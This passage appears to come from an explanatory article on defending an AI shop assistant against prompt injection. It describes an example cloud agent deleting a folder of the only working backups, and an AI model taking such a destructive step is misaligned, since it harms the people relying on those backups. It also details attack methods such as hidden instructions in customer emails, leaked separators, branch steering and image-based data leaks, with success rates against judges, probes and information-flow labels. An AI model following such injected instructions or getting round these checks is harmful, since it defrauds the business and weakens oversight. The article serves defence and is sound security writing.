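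The tests covered three models from 2025. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the risky tool in 100% of tests at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 97.2% of tests at temperature 0 and in 100% at the other two. The main experiment had 36 tools, so 97.2% corresponds to 35 tests out of 36, one fewer than at the other temperatures. Without the malicious memory, none of the models used the risky tool.

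The result fits the worked example, because temperature has little effect on an outcome that is already almost certain. It doesn't show that temperature never matters, since the agent's instructions allowed it to follow a user's strong long-term preferences, which made this attack unusually easy. A harder attack, in which the stored instruction changed the order of the agent's steps, succeeded in 53% to 69% of tests, but Xu and colleagues did not test the harder attack at other temperatures.

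The context mattered much more. Storing system rules separately from user preferences and telling the agent to put the rules first cut Claude's rate from 97.2% to 2.8% in one of the two software frameworks tested. The same change was less effective for Gemini, whose rate was still 63.9%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, studied direct jailbreaks with 100 harmful prompts. As the temperature rose, the average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat, except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied.

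The worked example behaves similarly. With nine weak versions of the email and one strong one, the average success rate per attempt is 10% under greedy decoding, 7% at temperature 0.5, 10.5% at temperature 1 and 22% at temperature 2. Under greedy decoding, nine of the emails never work and one always does. A tester who looked only at the average would miss this and might conclude that greedy decoding was as safe as sampling at temperature 1.

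### Randomness as a defence

If repeatability helps an attacker rehearse, a less predictable system might help the defender. Many applications put separators around untrusted text to show the model where it begins and ends. An attacker who knows the closing separator can copy it into an email and add instructions after it, which then seem to come from the developer. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes choosing separators at random for each request, and reports that this stopped over 98% of injections.

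The original method picks from a fixed list of 84 separator pairs. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) instead generate a new pair for every request, so attackers can't reuse a leaked separator. On Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced one attack's success rate from 88% to 38%. The success rate of another attack, which split its instructions into pieces, fell from 87% to 13%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first attack's success rate went from 45% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

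These gains probably don't come from unpredictability. The first attack used the same fixed text in both conditions, no separator leaked during those tests, and the older method already chose at random. The new separators are longer and look different, which may make them easier for the model to recognise. A test with one fixed separator in the new style could settle this, but Dorzhiev and Liu did not run one.

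Random separators also make resending an attack worthwhile again, even under greedy decoding, because each request has a different context. If an attack succeeds with 38% of separators, five independent attempts have about a 91% chance of at least one success. The separators are also only text, which the model may ignore. Llama repeated its separators every time an attack told it to. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

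Smoothing uses randomness differently. The application makes several slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the majority decision. An attack that depends on exact wording may fail on most of the copies. Suppose the assistant uses five copies and each one independently leads to a refund with probability $p$. The majority approves the refund with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^j (1-p)^{5-j}$$

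This is about 0.1% when $p$ is 0.05 and 68% when $p$ is 0.6. Voting therefore makes weak attacks succeed less often and strong ones more often, much as lowering the temperature does. Its advantage is that an attack has to work across many small changes to its text, but it requires running the model five times.

Voting between different models may work better, because wording that fools one may not fool another. Maloyan tested this on models that judge other models' answers. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the differences between the models. Repeating the same model would give much less protection against wording that reliably fools it.

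### Whether deterministic testing hides rare failures

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should not make determinism their default goal, partly because it hides rare failures. If a model's most likely response to a prompt is safe, a test with greedy decoding records no risk, even if the model would sometimes give a harmful response under sampling.

The reasoning is sound, but the paper gives weak evidence for the size of the effect. It lists a small DeepSeek model as failing on 3% of prompts under greedy decoding and on 28% when an attacker can draw eight responses. It describes such results as simulated, so they illustrate the argument but don't show how often the model actually fails.

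The criticism applies most directly to a company that tests with greedy decoding and then deploys with sampling. If the company used the same deterministic settings for both, a harmful response that greedy decoding never selects for a given context could not occur with that exact context. Larsen's results are consistent with this, since fewer requests changed between refusal and compliance at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.

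Sampling is still useful for testing a deterministic application, because it shows how close each attack is to succeeding. Greedy decoding gives the same safe result for an attack with a 5% chance of success under sampling and one with a 45% chance. Twenty sampled runs would produce about one success for the first and nine for the second. The second attack needs attention before deployment, because a small edit might push it past 50% and make it work every time under greedy decoding.

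Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression tests and audits. They also note that determinism makes an exploit reliably reproducible once someone has found it. This helps both the attacker and the developer who has to confirm the problem and check the fix.

### How much of the danger comes from randomness

Christodorescu and colleagues compared a language model used for security to a processor flag that works only with some probability. Deterministic decoding would remove the probability, so the model would always allow or always refuse a given input. But the model's decision would still depend on wording that the attacker chooses. A real processor flag stops the computer from running stored data as a program, whatever the data contain, so an attacker gains nothing by rewriting the data.

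Randomness accounts for part of the danger. In the worked example, greedy decoding reduces the success of ten weak attacks from 40% to zero, and an attacker who can only resend a fixed text may never succeed. The missing boundary between instructions and data matters more when the attacker can revise the text. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest this is a large part of the problem, because revised attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded far more often than resending the original text could have.

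Deterministic decoding also wouldn't solve the problem Rajagopalan and Rao call non-determinism, because an agent can repeat a path exactly even if nobody could have predicted it.

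## Which defences depend on the model's behaviour and which do not

Repeatable output would not stop a hostile email, so the shop's assistant needs other defences. Some rely on a trained model to decide whether a text or an action is safe, and an attacker can try to change that decision by changing the words. Others rely on ordinary code, which decides using facts such as whose account a request came from and what an order cost.

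Engineers often call defences that depend on the model's behaviour probabilistic and those that don't deterministic. Chance is only part of the difference, because an attacker can also search for an email that gets past even a classifier that always gives the same result for the same input. In deterministic enforcement, code outside the model applies a rule to each proposed call and gives the same result whatever text led the model to propose it.

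### Defences in which a model decides

Safety training changes the main model so that it gives less weight to instructions in the text it retrieves. An injection classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an attack. An activation probe makes a similar estimate from the main model's activations, the internal numbers that model computes while reading or writing. A judge model labels an answer or a proposed action as safe or unsafe, and a system can combine the labels from several judges by vote.

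Training can make a large difference to how well a model resists attacks. Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser environments with hidden attacks, making ten attempts in each. Without other safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. But 29.7% succeeded against the more capable Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5, so a company that moves to a more capable model may not get a more resistant one.

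A model used to judge whether responses are harmful can give different verdicts on identical text. Monteuuis and colleagues measured this using Llama Guard, a family of open models that label harmful content. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labelled the response harmful ten times in a row. For Crescendo, an attack that works up to a harmful request over several turns, the measured success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, repeating the judgement never changed the result.

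Requiring ten matching verdicts makes the fall much steeper than requiring one would. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time will be judged harmful ten times in a row only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The test set also had only ten prompts. Still, a company that uses such a judge as a filter gives an attacker a reason to resend a blocked email, unless the company sets the judge's temperature to zero.

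Activation probes give steadier verdicts. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models to recognise spam and the sentiment of film reviews, then ran them with different batch sizes and number formats. When the probes read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When only the batch size varied and the format was FP32, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

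The share of verdicts that changed rose to 2.8% when the probes read activations while the model was writing. Nearly all of these changes came from runs in which rounding had already led the model to write different text. Where the text differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where it matched. A probe that checks an email before the model replies should therefore be more consistent than one that monitors the reply. Khatri did not test hostile inputs, and an attacker who can write an email that scores just under a probe's threshold can get past it without numerical noise.

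### Votes and layers

Several models reviewing the same action may catch a problem that one would miss. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel of models that reviews changes an agent proposes to cloud systems. In one example, an agent short of disk space deletes a folder called "/backups/active/", which holds the database's only working restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so an ordinary access check would allow it.

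In tests on the researchers' own platform, a single judge approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel's review typically added 1.5 to 4.1 seconds. The comparison left out ambiguous cases, where judges probably disagree most.

As with Maloyan's committee of models, the benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistake. If three judges each approve 18.5% of unsafe changes, all three would approve about 0.6% ($0.185^3$) if their errors were independent, but still 18.5% if they always made the same mistakes. For this reason, He and Yu require different model families on the panel. They also warn that the judges have to read the agent's evidence, so an instruction hidden in a log file could reach every judge.

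Combining different kinds of check has a similar aim. Besides the classifier that checks tool calls, Anthropic's auto mode uses probes to inspect the results that tools return. The table gives the browser results for models with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
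| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The drop from 71 scenarios to none for Mythos 5 is strong evidence that these safeguards stop attacks the model would otherwise follow. For Opus 5, zero in 129 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

Probes alone achieved less in other tests. In the Shade coding test, they cut the number of scenarios broken for Opus 5 from 13 to 4 out of 40. For Mythos 5, the number rose from 8 to 11, although slightly fewer attempts succeeded overall. The classifier on outgoing calls may account for much of the browser result, but Anthropic did not report the two layers separately for the browser test.

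Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat both layers independently. An attack could pass both if its input looks harmless and the action it leads to looks ordinary. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code succeeded in most attempts with auto mode on.

### Rules that ordinary code applies

The UK National Cyber Security Centre has doubts about delimiters and training as defences, which is a reason to put firm limits outside the model. Ordinary code can apply the identity checks that NIST recommends for every API request.

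Suppose the model can propose a refund but supplies only the order number. The refund service could then run code like this:

```
order = orders.get(call.order_id, owner=session.customer)
if order is missing or order.already_refunded:
    refuse
if order.age_in_days > 30:
    refuse
if order.total > 100:
    wait for staff approval of this exact refund
refunds.create(order.id, order.total, to=order.payment_card)
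```

The first line authorises the call under the customer's identity. The application takes that identity from an authenticated login or sender address, never from the text of the email. If the hidden paragraph names someone else's order, the lookup finds nothing. This also addresses the confused deputy problem, because the assistant can no longer use its own broad permissions on a stranger's behalf.

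Least privilege means giving each task only the tools and data it needs. An assistant that answers refund emails doesn't need to open web pages or read the whole customer database. Arceo and Narsing use a default-deny policy, which refuses any access that no rule explicitly permits. Their software checks permissions when a request arrives, before it selects a data store or model, and when it reads stored records.

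Rajagopalan and Rao give a formula for combining permissions when one step of an agent's work leads to another. If $A$ is the set of allowed resources and $D$ the set of denied ones, the new step gets

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{previous}} \cap A_{\text{tool}} \cap A_{\text{organisation}}$$

$$D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{previous}} \cup D_{\text{tool}} \cup D_{\text{organisation}}$$

A resource stays available only if every policy allows it, so permissions can shrink from step to step but never grow, whatever text the model reads. This proof doesn't cover misuse of a permission the agent already has.

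An application can also limit which arguments the model controls. The refund code takes the amount and the payment card from the order instead of from the model, and mail code can take the recipient from the customer's account.

Blocking outbound channels requires more than a list of permitted network services. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a firewall permits email, an attacker can still use an injected prompt to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The application has to check each message's recipient and where its contents came from. It also has to check links and remove images that load automatically, since EchoLeak used an image to send data out.

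Human approval is only partly deterministic. Code can block any payment over £100 until a member of staff presses a button, but it can't guarantee that the person reads the request.

### Labels that follow the data

Rules about amounts and recipients don't help much with free text, such as the body of a reply. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data and carries the labels along as an agent works.

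An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If document $x$ has the permitted readers $R_x$ and document $y$ has $R_y$, then a summary of both has

$$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y$$

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the other, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. It can block a consequential action unless the decision to take it came from trusted data, and it can block data from being sent to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

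Applied simply, these rules would make the shop's assistant almost useless, because customers' emails are untrusted and the refund tool would become unavailable as soon as the model read one. FIDES partly avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables. The planner, the model that chooses tools, receives only a variable's name and can pass the contents to a tool without reading them. If the planner needs information from the text, it can call a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read the text and store the answer in another variable.

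Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without label checks and none against FIDES with them. None succeeded against the basic agent with label checks either. The checks provided the guarantee, then, and the variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, as these completion rates without attacks show:

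| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks failed because the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules prohibit. Other failures were GPT-4o's own mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

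The count of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company has no list of the fields attacks will use. They also didn't count attacks that only altered text, such as a hidden instruction that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary.

Labels can be too strict and too lax in the same system. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with its own tracking method on 400 test scenarios. FIDES flagged 94 of 140 cases in which untrusted data was present but had no effect on the sensitive action. It missed 23 of 40 cases in which the data influenced the action indirectly, by changing which path the agent took. Costa and colleagues state that their guarantee excludes these indirect flows, because blocking them all would prevent too many ordinary tasks.

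### Making the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, a system from 2025, separates planning from untrusted text more strictly. A planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program before the agent retrieves anything. A quarantined model processes the retrieved text, and an interpreter runs the program and checks each call. For the shop, the program might look like this:

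```
claim = quarantined_model(email, fields=[order_id, damaged])
order = orders.get(claim.order_id, owner=session.customer)
if claim.damaged and order.age_in_days <= 30:
    refunds.create(order.id, order.total)
```

A hidden paragraph can't add nine more refunds, because the program contains only one refund step and the planner never reads the paragraph. It can still make the quarantined model report that an undamaged kettle is damaged. Researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker picks among paths already in the program. The design closely resembles the shop's old refund code, except that a model fills in the form.

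In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. It reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, so the results are weak evidence of how much protection CaMeL would add for a newer model facing a determined attacker.

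On a benchmark of multi-step professional work, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write the code that processes a tool's result before the tool returns it, so developers must document the exact format of every result in advance.

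The remaining 0.2% came from a gap between agents. In one demonstration, in which every agent was running CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge put the summary inside its request to a third agent, whose planner treated everything in that request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

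Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction built from a tool's output. No attacks then succeeded, but task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average. A company can therefore lose the guarantee by connecting two agents that are each secure on their own.

### What structured output can and cannot do

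Many developers require a model to produce structured output, such as a refund request with an order number and an amount. Constrained decoding can guarantee the format by ruling out any token that would break it, which prevents malformed calls and extra fields. But it can't establish whether the request is legitimate. A request to refund order 4471 looks the same whether the customer's kettle is actually cracked or hidden text misled the model into believing it was.

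A narrow format limits how much an attacker can pass through it. A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and three for a choice among eight actions. Costa and colleagues propose allowing a planner to act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because one bit can hardly contain a new instruction. An attacker who controls that answer could still get a refund approved, though, if the question is whether the item arrived damaged.

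In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) use similar restrictions and acknowledge that a compromised model can still return a permitted value that is false. The application's designer has to decide whether to trust that value.

### The hostile email under these rules

Suppose Dan, a real customer, asks for a refund on order 4471, an undamaged £38 kettle, and hides several instructions in his email. The shop uses the program and the refund code above. Its mail code replies only to the address on the account and removes images and outside links.

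| What the email asks for | What the rules do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on Dan's last ten orders | The program has one refund step | At most one refund |
| £380 for the kettle | The amount comes from the order | £38 at most |
| Another customer's order history | The lookup covers only Dan's account | Blocked |
| A copy of the reply to an outside address | The recipient comes from the account | Blocked |
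| An image address containing order details | The mail code removes the image | Blocked |
| A refund for damage that didn't happen | The order is recent and the amount is correct | Paid |
| A summary telling staff that a manager approved the other nine refunds | No rule checks whether a summary is true | Staff see it |

Dan could have lied on the old form too, so the false damage claim is mainly a question of how much evidence the shop wants before it pays. The summary is more worrying, because an employee who believes it may issue nine refunds by hand. The shop could show staff that the statement in the summary came from the customer's email, or accept approvals only from a record that managers update directly.

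The identity check also weakens when the user has broad permissions. Suppose a member of staff asks the assistant to process the day's refund requests. Staff may refund any customer, so the lookup accepts any order number. A hostile email could lead the quarantined model to return the number of an accomplice's recent order. The service would then pay the accomplice, because the amount, the card and the staff member's authority would all be valid. Running each email's refund under the sender's identity would block this payment, but only if the application can tell which customer sent each email.

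### What fixed rules cost

The most serious objection to fixed rules is that they make agents less useful without always making them safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, a least-privilege policy called Progent cut useful task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with results. A simplified version of CaMeL hardly changed the attack success rate. Only one defence in that comparison gave a measurable improvement, and it worked by training the model to resist injections.

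*INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, which applied the checks to shell commands. Its version of CaMeL was a filter on those commands, not the full system. Such rules are also hard to apply to a shell, where one command can read, change or send almost anything. A refund service that accepts only an order number is much easier to restrict. Still, the result suggests that deterministic verdicts do not guarantee that a defence will work.

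Some of the reported loss comes from an uneven comparison. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that many real agents without such rules ask a person to approve every consequential action. Earlier studies counted those agents' completed tasks without accounting for the approvals. With no approvals allowed, a basic agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES introduced in the paper, completed 59.1%.

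Prudentia gains by giving the planner the rules, so that the planner avoids reading untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text once instead of approving each resulting action, so an email listing ten jobs leads to one question instead of ten. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

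One objection to approval requests is that people stop reading them when they see too many. If the shop handles 10,000 emails a day and 5% need approval, staff face 500 decisions a day, and a hostile request among them may get only a glance. Letting users endorse an email as trusted should help by reducing the number of requests, but each decision then matters more, because a user who misses a hidden paragraph makes it trusted for every later step. Kravchenko and colleagues instead tie each approval to one exact call, so that an attacker cannot reuse it for a different recipient or amount. This is safer for payments but interrupts staff more often.

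Blocking a call doesn't have to end the task. When APPA blocks a call, it returns a list of permitted next steps, such as completing a missing step, asking for approval or having approved software remove the sensitive data. The agent can also read risky text in a temporary branch that returns only a restricted answer. Kravchenko and colleagues report task completion between 64.2% and 91%, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. The runs used AgentThreatBench, a benchmark from the security organisation OWASP, and a set of simulated company tasks, under policies written for the tests.

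*CausalArmor* (2026) cleans untrusted text only when that text dominates the model's decision, which keeps ordinary tasks fast. The protection is not fully deterministic, because whether the cleaning happens depends on a measurement of the model's behaviour.

The work of writing policies is harder to reduce. Someone has to decide which fields outsiders can change, who may read each document and which actions need approval, then keep those decisions current as tools change. The guarantees of FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia also depend on trustworthy tool descriptions, so they wouldn't cover the altered description in Microsoft's invoice example. And the cloud agent couldn't have learned from any list of permissions that "active" meant the only working backups.

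A company can start before it has labelled everything, however. APPA marks data from an unlabelled tool as unknown and lets the agent keep working with it. If a sensitive call later depends on that data and no approved check can determine its label, the call fails. The shop could begin with rules for refunds, address changes and outgoing email, and label its other tools as those calls turn out to depend on unknown data.
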